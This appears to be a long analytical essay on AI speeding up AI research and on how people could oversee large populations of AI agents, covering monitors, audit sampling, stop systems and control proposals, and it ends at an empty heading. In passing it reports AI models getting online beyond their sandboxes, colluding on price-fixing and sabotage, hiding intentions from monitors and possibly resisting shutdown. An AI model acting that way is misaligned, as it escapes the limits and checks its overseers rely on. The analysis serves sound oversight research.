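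*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains how research differs from production. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm. Extra researchers help only if they can do different things at the same time and combine the results.

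Suppose a company gets 1,000 times as many researchers overnight. If λ is 0.4, progress becomes 1,000^0.4, or about 16, times as fast. If λ is 0.7, it becomes about 126 times as fast. Nobody knows the right value for a population of copies, and the difference between these two values alone changes the forecast about eightfold.

The boost also fades if the number of researchers then stays the same. With λ and β both at 0.4, each doubling of the technology slows progress by about a quarter, so after ten doublings the pace is roughly what it was before the boost.

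An intelligence explosion requires research effort to keep growing along with the technology. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and better algorithms let those chips do proportionally more of it, each doubling of A also doubles R. The extra effort multiplies the pace by 2^λ, while the increased difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling raises the pace by about 15%, so each takes less time than the last. If the exponents are swapped, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

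We can roughly estimate which exponent is larger from past growth rates. When progress is steady, growth in effort just offsets the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. If effort had doubled every two years while algorithms doubled in quality every year, λ would be twice β. The loop should then accelerate once AI can handle the whole development cycle, from choosing questions to testing the new system, a possibility Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. This inference assumes that the formula still holds with far more researchers than any field has ever had.

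### Trammell's ceiling

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, doubts that it will. In the standard formula, a large enough team can make progress arbitrarily fast. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. If they had an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once, and a larger team would become useful.

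He calls such tools "parallelization technology" and includes agent teams among them. In his version of the formula, the effort that counts is either what a company has or what it can use at once, whichever is smaller. A company that has a million AI researchers but can usefully coordinate only 50,000 will progress as if it had 50,000. What happens next depends on how quickly it can raise that ceiling:

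1. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, it makes no difference, and the standard formula gives the right answer.
2. If it rises more slowly than research effort, but fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of new ideas, progress still accelerates, but less sharply.
3. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may bring faster growth without making it accelerate indefinitely.

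An example with invented numbers keeps λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, and assumes the company has already hit the ceiling. If the ceiling doubles every time the technology does, each doubling raises the pace by 15%, as before. If the ceiling rises by 80%, the pace rises by only about 8%, and if it rises by 59%, the pace stays constant. A fairly small change in how well agents work together could therefore make the difference between an explosion and steady growth.

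One reason for a ceiling is that experiments and training runs contain steps that have to wait for earlier steps. As with Amdahl's law, more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten each one. The other reason is that a million researchers each have to find something useful to do and learn from one another's results. Copies of an AI should find this easier than people do, because they start with the same knowledge and can share files without years of training. Trammell thinks the switch from human to AI researchers could raise the ceiling a lot, but only once.

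The ceiling limits what a company gains from adding more AI researchers, but AI could speed up research in other ways. Models may get better at judging which experiments are worth running, and unlike human researchers, they won't leave to found a competitor. More varied teams could also help. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. AI teams today are much less varied than human ones, but he thinks they could eventually be more varied.

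He has identified a number that forecasters have left out, but he doesn't claim to know that it is low. To measure it, he suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and a fixed period to work on it. Researchers could find the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work, then repeat the test with better coordination tools.

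### Speed, numbers and quality

The formula treats research effort as a single quantity, but a company can get more effort from faster researchers, more of them or better ones. In 2025, Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compared three imaginary companies that all have the same total amount of computing:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
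|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Today's median | An ordinary mix | All among the world's best |
| Advanced chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they experience 50 years of work in one calendar year. At that speed, the company's chips seem few and slow to them.

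Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's achievements. If having slower, fewer and less able staff is such a handicap, then having faster, more numerous and more able staff should be a comparable advantage. They conclude that AutomatedCorp would improve its algorithms at least ten times, and probably about 20 times, as fast as NormalCorp.

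Their assumptions give the number of researchers a surprisingly small role. They use an exponent of 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 researchers but only 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000, because very large teams are harder to use well. Fifty times as many researchers then counts as only about 3.2 times as much labour (50^0.3). A researcher who works 50 times as fast does 50 times as much and needs no extra coordination. Together, speed and numbers multiply labour by about 160, before counting any improvement in the researchers' quality. The overall guess is only 20 because the researchers still have to share a limited supply of chips for experiments.

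The comparison isn't quite symmetrical in researcher quality. SlowCorp has lost its best people, while AutomatedCorp has raised everyone else to their level. If a few brilliant people make most of the discoveries, losing them could hurt progress more than adding thousands of equally brilliant colleagues would help it. Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that the AI researchers have varied enough ideas, which copies of current models often don't.

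Another difficulty is that two resources may need to be in balance. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water will lose most of the wheat, but a hundred times the usual amount will add very little. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, because the computing used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in 12 years without becoming useless. But companies had those 12 years to adapt. SlowCorp might do badly partly because its methods were designed for different conditions, and we can't infer anything about AutomatedCorp from that part of its handicap.

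They took the speed and the approximate number of copies from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland and others published in April 2025. In that scenario, a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of an expert programmer in March 2027, and its algorithms improve four times as fast as they would with people alone. By September it has 300,000 copies of a superhuman researcher, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, and its algorithms improve about 50 times as fast as with people alone. For a similar workforce, Greenblatt and Lifland guess a 20-fold speedup. So forecasters who largely agree about the number of copies can still disagree by more than a factor of two about the resulting pace.

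### METR's estimate at Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up real research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR measured the pace of Anthropic's progress using the company's version of Epoch AI's general index. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the previous pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. That could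 mean that earlier scores understated Anthropic's progress, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers.

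The limit to "well-specified tasks" is important because choosing what to research is not well specified, and in Epoch's trials models were weakest at work that needs judgement. If AI improves twice as fast only where answers are easy to check, the other parts of research may later slow its progress.

Even so, the result surprised people who follow this closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The scores of unreleased models show a sustained acceleration, though someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos arrived and otherwise no change in the rate. Mowshowitz puts progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, notes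 that the group behind that scenario now expects an intelligence explosion to begin in 2027.

The speed-up may also have begun before Anthropic recognised it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

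### How much extra labour a doubling implies

If overall progress has doubled, the researchers themselves must be getting far more than twice as much done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result:

1. A model's ability depends on its algorithms and on the computing used to train it. If computing grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
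2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two are equally important, the pace rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have grown by 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the necessary increase might be about tenfold.

This is close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. But the calculation depends heavily on the square root in the middle step, so the match is less impressive than it looks. If the exponent were 0.4, the range of 4 to 9 would become about 6 to 16, and if it were 0.7, the range would become about 3 to 5.

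Anthropic gets its extra labour by running many agents, but Cotra describes the benefit as speed. She pictures each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She warns against picturing the researcher as the head of a team of ten, since ten people rarely do ten times as much valuable work as one, and she doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same acceleration by hiring any number of people.

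### OpenAI's tokens and experiments

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The OpenAI figures that he also used to question large agent teams seem to support him. Tokens per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments rose by only 60%. If we treat tokens as research effort and experiments as the pace of progress, that pace rises with effort to the power of about 0.1, so 1,000 times the effort would only double it.

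That is too pessimistic, because token use started from almost nothing. Willison describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily spending rose from near zero in February to about $600 by late August. Human researchers were working the whole time, so total labour grew far less than 124-fold. OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in mid-August. If agents contributed practically nothing at the start, and if an agent's day is worth as much as a person's, total labour rose 4.1-fold, which gives an exponent of about 0.33. The calculation is rough, but it shows how much the exponent depends on what we count.

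The number of experiments isn't a good measure of progress either. OpenAI's supply of chips grew over the same period, so some of the increase might have happened without agents. But agents also help in ways that number doesn't measure. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding office hours.

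The amount of code researchers write is also hard to interpret as a measure of progress. A commenter on an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher, pointed out that if half of the work isn't coding and that half gets no faster, even instant coding could at most double output. Researchers might write far more than twice as much code, but much of it would be waste.

Naam wrote in a heading of his September essay that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's later estimate counts against that, but progress can double in speed without running away. Suppose each improvement made by people leads to a further improvement by AI that is half as large, which leads to another half as large as that, and so on. The total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2. Such a loop multiplies what people contribute but would die out without them, like Yudkowsky's reactor just below its threshold. In this simple model, a loop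 five to ten times too weak to sustain itself would add only about 11 to 25%, so METR's estimate suggests that the loop is stronger than Naam thought, but not necessarily strong enough to sustain itself. To find out, we would need to see whether progress keeps accelerating while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed.

### What each analogy predicts about takeoff

People who see advanced AI as a single mind usually expect a fast takeoff in one place. Once a system can improve itself, its lead should widen, with most of the gains coming from better algorithms and judgement. It would count against this view if a company automated nearly all its research and its rivals still stayed within a few months of it, or if each round of self-improvement took longer than the last. Today's leading companies are close to each other, which is some evidence for a less concentrated takeoff,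 but the evidence is weak while people still direct the research. Outsiders also mostly compare released models, so they might not notice if one company pulled ahead in private.

The population analogy implies a sudden increase in research effort once a copy can replace a good researcher. Any company with enough chips could get that increase, so several might accelerate at about the same time, and those able to run the most copies should gain the most. How long the acceleration lasted would depend on λ, β and Trammell's ceiling. METR's finding is consistent with the analogy, although it can't separate the effect of more copies from that of better ones. The analogy would be misleading if running ten times as many copies of the same model hardly changed the speed of progress, or if a few copies with excellent judgement were more useful than a million competent ones.

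People who see AI as a market or a society think progress depends on many contributors, including chip factories, laboratories and customers with unusual problems. They expect a broader takeoff that takes longer to reach the most advanced systems, though it could still be very fast by historical standards. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* supports part of this view. It estimates that private research explains only about 10% of productivity growth, while investment in equipment and other capital explains about 50%. If that pattern continues, AI would add more to the economy by doing ordinary work everywhere than by speeding up research.

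But these figures measure economic output, and an AI company could greatly improve its models in a year when farms and factories barely changed. If it did so without new data, customers or ideas from outside, that would be strong evidence against the market version of the organisation analogy. It would still be compatible with Dwarkesh Patel's automated firm, whose copies share everything they learn with one another and need not share any of it with competitors.

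## What the analogies imply for human oversight

The faster AI improves, the less time people have to notice that they are supervising it badly. People who expect advanced AI to be a single mind want to examine it thoroughly before release. The owner of a million copies of an AI can't examine each one and has to rely on management and audits, as large employers do. In a market or society of agents, a regulator may learn little from examining any one agent, so rules and institutions matter more.

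| | Single mind | Population of copies | Firm, market or society |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people inspect | The model's abilities and goals | A sample of the copies' work | Messages, payments and other dealings between agents |
| When | Before release | Throughout the work | Continuously, and again after an accident |
| Who inspects | The developer and outside testers | Managers, auditors and AI monitors | Regulators, courts, insurers and other AIs |
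| What a stop order must reach | One system, before it can resist | Every running copy | Every agent that took on part of the job, including other companies' agents |

One system may need all three approaches. A company could test a model before release, run 1,000 copies of it as a team, and let that team buy services from other companies' agents.

### Testing a model before release

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* fits the single-mind analogy closely. If a model's abilities reach the High threshold, OpenAI won't deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the higher Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, top management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

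Testing before release works best if a model can do little harm before it is released. In August 2026, OpenAI began rewriting its rules after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a security test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a training run's safety before they continue it. Ideally they would write a safety case, the kind of structured, evidence-based argument that nuclear engineers use. OpenAI admits that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

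Testing one copy can't show how copies will treat one another. Anthropic discovered price-fixing and sabotage among its models only when it ran several of them together.

Developers also have a financial interest in passing their own tests. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen public institutions so they can evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments. Outside testers would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models, as METR did at Anthropic.

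### How much people can read

Once copies are at work, somebody has to follow what they do. If 1,000 agents each write 50 tokens a second, at about three-quarters of a word per token, they produce 37,500 words a second. At a reading speed of four words a second, following them all would take 9,375 people reading around the clock, or about 39,000 people working 40-hour weeks.

Fifty tokens a second is fast but realistic. The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem averaged about 19 tokens a second each, and OpenAI's 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents averaged at least 41.

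Managers don't read everything their staff write, and overseers might likewise read only the messages that agents send each other. One person would need about 3,800 working years to read everything the Navier–Stokes team wrote. If the team's 2.7 million messages averaged 100 words, one person could read them in about ten working years, or ten people in about one. This is practical for an important project, but the messages would show only what the agents told each other, which may differ from what they did.

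Overseers could also approve only the important actions. If each of 1,000 agents takes one such action a minute, and a person needs 30 seconds to judge it, the company needs 500 people on duty at all times. Tomašev and colleagues expect human checking to become infeasible in practice at high volumes. They add that a very capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate the human checkers.

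### What a sample can show

Auditors deal with large volumes by reading a sample. The formula for many attempts at one problem also applies here, with bad runs in place of successful attempts. If one run in 1,000 is bad and the runs are independent, reading 3,000 gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad run. At 10,000 words per run, that takes about 2,100 hours, or a little over a year's work for one person. A company could afford this even for a very large population of copies.

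However, finding one bad run is much easier than finding all of them. If the agents complete a million runs, 1,000 will be bad, and the sample will contain about three of those. An audit of this size is a good way to discover a common fault, such as agents that mark customers' complaints as resolved without solving them, but it's unlikely to prevent a rare disaster. If one run in a million is catastrophic, auditors would have to read about three million for the same 95% chance of finding one, and by then the damage might already have happened. Auditors may also miss bad runs that they read, and if they recognise only half, they need to read twice as many runs.

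Independence matters because faults often cluster. Suppose the agents work in 1,000 batches of 1,000 runs, and a corrupted file ruins every run in one batch. One run in 1,000 is still bad, but an auditor who reads three whole batches has only a 0.3% chance of finding the problem. An auditor who picks 3,000 runs at random from all the batches has a 95% chance. Random selection doesn't help find a flaw that nothing has triggered yet. If every copy would mishandle a bank panic, but no panic has occurred, 3,000 clean records provide no evidence about how the copies would handle one.

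Overseers can find more bad runs if an AI monitor chooses what they read than if they read a random sample. Suppose 1,000 of a million runs are bad, and a monitor flags 90% of the bad runs and 1% of the good ones. It will flag 900 bad runs and 9,990 good ones. About one in 12 of these 10,890 runs is bad, while a random sample of the same size would contain only about 11 bad runs. The weakness is that nobody will read the 100 bad runs the monitor missed.

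### How likeness between copies helps and hurts

Copies are easier to inspect than people because they are so alike. An employer who interviews one of 1,000 accountants learns little about the other 999. Testers can put a model through the same dilemma thousands of times, with small variations, before any copy starts work, and what they learn applies to every copy. If they find a fault, the developer may be able to correct it everywhere with a single update.

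Overseers can thoroughly test a model's weights once per version because its copies share them, but they have to keep checking each copy's context for false information.

A flaw shared by every copy of an AI model also appears everywhere the model is used. If a bank employs 1,000 loan officers, each with their own prejudices, an applicant whom one officer rejects unfairly may succeed with another. But 1,000 copies of a model with the same prejudice would all give the applicant the same answer.

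A monitor may share the agents' flaw. Suppose the monitor that missed 100 bad runs came from a different developer than the agents. A monitor that runs on the agents' own model might miss 600, because it would accept the same faulty reasoning. More copies of that monitor would hardly help, and even another company's model may miss some of the same faults. To find monitors that miss different faults, overseers could insert known faults into a set of runs and record which ones each monitor catches.

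### Testing the comparison with employees

Principal–agent theory is the economics of delegation. A principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent, such as a manager, whose interests or information differ from the principal's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the classic 1976 account by Michael Jensen and William Meckling, who divided the cost of delegation into three parts:

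- what the principal spends on monitoring the agent
- what the agent spends on guarantees of good behaviour, which economists call bonding
- the residual loss, meaning the harm from decisions that still differ from what the principal would have chosen

Giving an AI agent more freedom reduces the cost of monitoring but increases the residual loss, because more actions can go wrong.

An AI agent can act against its principal's wishes without being lazy or greedy. It may follow an incomplete instruction too literally, or rely on a web page that the principal never saw and wouldn't have trusted. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't say which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask for permission, or whether it may delegate to other agents. Kolt warns that incentives,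 monitoring and enforcement might all work poorly when agents make decisions that people can't interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale.

*Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) separates what a principal doesn't know before hiring an agent from what the principal can't see afterwards. Employers deal with the first problem by screening applicants. Screening works unusually well for copies of an AI model, because a company can test the exact model it will use as often as it likes. Hidden actions are harder to deal with, and several of the usual remedies don't apply to AI.

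Pay is the standard remedy for managers whose interests differ from their employer's, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that pay "has no purchase" on an artificial agent. Developers reward models during training, but those rewards shape the model and don't give it a reason to try harder once it is finished.

Pay can still influence the company that runs the agent. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), the operator chooses which model to use and how much effort to buy, and the customer can't observe either choice. As an invented example, suppose a job is worth $100 to the customer. A good model costs $6 to run and succeeds 90% of the time, while a cheap one costs $1 and succeeds 50% of the time. For a fixed fee, the operator makes $5 more by using the cheap model. If the customer instead pays a percentage of the $100 only when the job succeeds, the good model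 earns the operator more at any rate above 12.5%.

Even when they aren't paid, AI agents on a team might leave the hard work to others. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a game to test this, in which one agent does the work of looking something up but the next agent gets most of the benefit. The game measures the search, communication and final result separately, so researchers can see where effort is missing.

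Dismissal normally removes a bad employee and warns the rest. If a manager stops a misbehaving copy of a model and starts another, the replacement has the same weights, and the other copies may get no information about what happened. Replacing the copy helps if the fault lay in its notes, but otherwise the new one may do the same thing. Dismissing the underlying worker means withdrawing the model, and the company then loses its entire staff at once.

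*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) considers giving personal agents something to lose. An agent that works for someone over many weeks would have a continuing identity, with its own memory and reputation, and could lose these through bad work. The paper's framework counts this possible loss as an incentive only if the agent's behaviour responds to it, and measures the response. Measuring it is a sensible precaution, but an incentive that worked would create another danger, because an agent that acts to preserve itself has a reason to resist being shut down.

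*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) notes that a reputation informs employers and gives workers a reason to behave well. The first function carries over very well to AI. Thousands of customers can quickly build a record of one model, and one copy's record is good evidence of how the next will behave, at least until the developer changes the model. It is much less certain that a copy will behave better to protect its own reputation, though its developer may well improve the product to protect the company's.

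Whistleblowing depends heavily on how much workers differ. If each of 1,000 employees independently has a 1% chance of reporting a crime, somebody almost certainly will. If 1,000 copies of an AI all respond to the crime in the same way, the chance that anyone reports it may be only 1%. Developers could train the copies to report wrongdoing, which might make them more reliable than people who fear for their jobs. But if the training fails in some situation, it may fail for all the copies, and the crime would go unreported.

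The oversight tools that carry over best don't rely on the agent's motives. The Coalition for Secure AI's *The Future of Agentic Security* (2026) says that companies using agents should keep the same aims as before, including records that auditors can check, separation of duties, and "least privilege", which means giving each worker only the access that the job requires. An agent that can't open the payroll system can't misuse it, whatever its goals. Companies may have to enforce these aims differently when agents pass work to each other in ordinary language.

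Davies (2026), in *a bad tool always blames the workman*, instead compares agents to the macros that office workers write to automate tasks in Word and Excel. Some bank employees have macros so large that they amount to business software, stored in a private folder. Someone who thinks of agents this way will ask who set them up, what systems they can reach and who maintains them. These are good questions that the comparison with employees can obscure. But an agent chooses its own steps, whereas a macro repeats the ones somebody wrote, so reading an agent's instructions in advance reveals much less about what it will do.

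### Four layers of protection

Tomašev and colleagues, who proposed that general ability might first appear in a network of narrower agents, want to regulate the network as well as its members. They recommend four layers of protection:

- Market design sets the rules for agents' dealings with one another. Every agent has an identity linked to a legal owner, and some have to put down a deposit, which they forfeit if they act maliciously or negligently. Automatic brakes slow activity down, or pause it, when it becomes dangerous.
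- Baseline agent safety is a minimum standard for each agent. Agents must resist manipulation and allow authorised people to stop them, and they work in restricted computing environments, or sandboxes.
- Monitoring and oversight combine automated tools with trained, independent people who have the power to intervene. The overseers keep their exact warning thresholds secret and change them from time to time.
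- Regulation adds legal liability, insurance priced according to risk, limits on how much power any group of agents can accumulate, and international standards.

The market rules can be specific. Suppose agents share a database, and one of them keeps adding summaries that are 95% the same as existing entries. These near-duplicates make everyone's searches slower and less accurate, so the agent would pay a high fee for each one. An agent that added new, verifiable information would pay little.

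Tomašev and colleagues recognise that safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careful owners may lose business to careless ones. They suggest safety certificates, which customers would pay extra for. This should work when a bad agent's mistakes hurt the customer, but not when they hurt strangers, because the customer then has little reason to pay more. Liability and insurance could correct this by making the owner of a careless agent pay for the harm, provided that investigators can trace it through a long chain of agents.

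The layers also need to fail in different circumstances to protect people. If the monitor, the automated judge and the traders all run on one model, a single blind spot could defeat several layers at once. A company, a government or the agents themselves could also take control of the identity register and the emergency brakes and disable them, so Tomašev and colleagues want the people who run them to be accountable to others.

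### Separation of powers among AIs

Evans and colleagues propose preventing such a takeover by dividing power among AIs, much as constitutions divide it among branches of government. A labour department's AI might check whether a company's hiring system discriminates against some applicants. A court's AI might check whether another government AI's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Each AI would have its own explicit values, such as fairness or due process, and people would still hold some of the roles. Evans and colleagues argue that correcting AIs one at a time, as a parent corrects a child, can't work for billions of agents.

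One analogy for overseeing AI is a courtroom, which functions because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. This arrangement works less well if copies of one model fill all three roles. Human judges and jurors bring different experience to a case, but the copies might all accept the same bad argument.

Copies of a model don't need different weights to oppose each other. Copies of an Anthropic model strongly opposed each other when their tasks conflicted, so a copy told to find fault with a hiring system will probably try. It may still overlook faults that the model can't recognise. Governments could reduce that problem by buying the auditor and the hiring system from different developers, and by having people review a sample of the cases where the two agree.

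Separation of powers can also apply within a single project. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, points out that many systems let an agent plan its work, carry it out and then judge the result. Ruan would give these jobs to three separate branches, with independent checks before any irreversible action. The idea is sound, but Ruan supports the design with a worked example of an international payment rather than a trial. Ruan also works for a foundation that promotes its own blockchain platform for this purpose.

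### Davenport's case for banning large swarms

The business writer Tom Davenport thinks that large groups of agents are the problem. Davenport (2026), in *It’s the Agents, Stupid!*, argues as follows:

1. Agents behave well and accurately only if people stay closely involved.
2. People can keep track of only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten".
3. As the number of agents grows, so does the potential for mischief.
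4. Relying on agents to monitor one another is no substitute for human monitoring.
5. Governments should therefore outlaw large swarms.

Davenport's limit is about right for some kinds of supervision. If each agent takes one important action every five minutes, and a person needs 30 seconds to check it, one full-time supervisor can manage ten agents. But if each agent writes 50 tokens a second, it would take 94 people to read everything the ten agents write.

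The number of agents is an imperfect guide to danger. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that in September 2026, one OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it. A limit of ten agents would have allowed that agent but prevented the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Navier–Stokes result, as well as Anthropic's use of 45 agents to find security flaws.

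Davenport could reply that laws often use imperfect measures. Speed limits forbid some safe driving, but the police can measure speed much more easily than carelessness. Similarly, inspectors could count agents more easily than judge their goals. Governments could also preserve much of the benefit by licensing exceptions, such as mathematical work in a closed environment where a computer checks the result.

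A harder problem is deciding what counts as a swarm. A company that runs one agent for each of 10,000 customers has 10,000 agents, but most of them don't interact. A law that counted only agents that are supposed to work together would have missed the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in July 2026, which were supposed to work separately. The law would have to cover agents that can communicate, whether or not anyone wants them to.

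Some organisations prefer to manage small teams of agents more closely. *Agent swarms*, from the UK's environment department (Defra), describes an experiment in which specialist agents produce policy analysis under a central coordinator and a person has to approve the work. Approval suits policy papers because they have no effect until somebody acts on them, but it is less useful when agents change live systems as they work.

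A ban would also do little to stop people who already intend to break the law. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) worry about swarms that manipulate public opinion. In the preprint, they recommend that online platforms constantly watch for swarms, that developers test how persuasive their models are, and that the United Nations support an observatory for AI influence campaigns.

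### OpenAI's safeguards and central stop

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, combines several of these approaches. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes. When its staff start using a model, the company tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. After public release, OpenAI also guards against misuse. It trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitors detect that a model has got online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

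OpenAI uses AI to do most of the reading. Monitors examine the models' written reasoning and pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a run stops if staff can't clear an alert within 30 minutes. TechSpot reports that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models. Monitoring 1,000 agents would therefore take about as much computing power as running another 200, which is far more practical than hiring 9,375 readers. But OpenAI acknowledges that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its motives, and that this kind of monitoring can lead a model to hide its intentions.

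OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks all the work models do on the company's research computers. When a person or a monitor decides to stop a research job, the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that the system stops a job by refusing its next request to the model. If the stop system breaks down, it refuses requests by default. This default already covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research.

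The two and a half hours in September was how long the agent ran, whereas the 35 seconds begin only after somebody has decided to act, so the two figures are not directly comparable. In 35 seconds, 1,000 agents at our assumed speed write 1.3 million words. If staff spend half an hour considering an alert, the agents write 67.5 million. Most of the delay is therefore likely to come from noticing a problem and deciding what to do. Monitors can pause a job without waiting for staff when the risk is high, which saves time, but false alarms will interrupt useful work.

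A central order to stop suits the single-mind analogy best, as long as the mind runs only on computers that the developer controls. If the AI is more like a population, the order also has to reach copies outside the research system. OpenAI has separate arrangements for its public services, but no developer can recall a model whose weights people have downloaded. CPO Magazine describes a bill that would let the US Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a dangerous model, with fines of up to $20 million a day for developers that fail to comply. Such a law wouldn't stop downloaded copies either, because developers can't switch off other people's computers.

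In a market of agents, stopping one may leave its work running elsewhere. If an agent has asked three other companies' agents to buy shares, those agents may keep buying after it stops. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want every system to keep track of the tasks its agents delegate, so that a stop order can also reach the agents doing those tasks. They also want a safe way to restart, since an unnecessary stop could do serious harm if a hospital or a payment network depended on the agents.

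## Whether metaphors change judgement and law

People who picture advanced AI differently also recommend different kinds of oversight, but the picture may not be the reason. Someone who already wants strict testing before release may call AI a single mind because that description supports the policy. Anil Seth objects to calling agents "civilisations", and Evans and colleagues claim that the single-mind picture misdirects policy. Both assume that the description itself changes what people conclude. To test this, researchers have to give similar people different metaphors and compare their answers.

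### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, tested whether metaphors change how people think about crime. They first asked 28 people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. People wanted to catch the beast and kill or cage it, and to find the source of the virus and stop it spreading. They then gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. All the students saw the same crime figures, but half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it.

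Among students who read a report describing crime as a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or jails, compared with 56% of those whose report described it as a virus. The others proposed social reforms, such as better schools. Only 3% of the students said the metaphor had influenced them most, while the vast majority pointed to the report's statistics.

Four online experiments looked at how the effect works:

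- With 253 people and a single changed word ("beast" or "virus"), 71% and 54% proposed enforcement. Some had simply asked for more police, so the researchers also asked what the police were for. When they reclassified those answers, the figures became 59% and 37%.
- Another 235 people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor. The figures were 64% and 65%, so seeing the word wasn't enough. It had to describe crime.
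- When 178 people chose one of four subjects to investigate before advising the city, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group chose police or prisons.
- When the metaphor came in the last sentence instead of the first, the effect disappeared.

The last two results suggest that a metaphor works by changing how people read what follows it. A phrase such as "defense systems have weakened" can mean different things depending on whether the reader has a beast or a virus in mind.

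### The follow-up that found no effect

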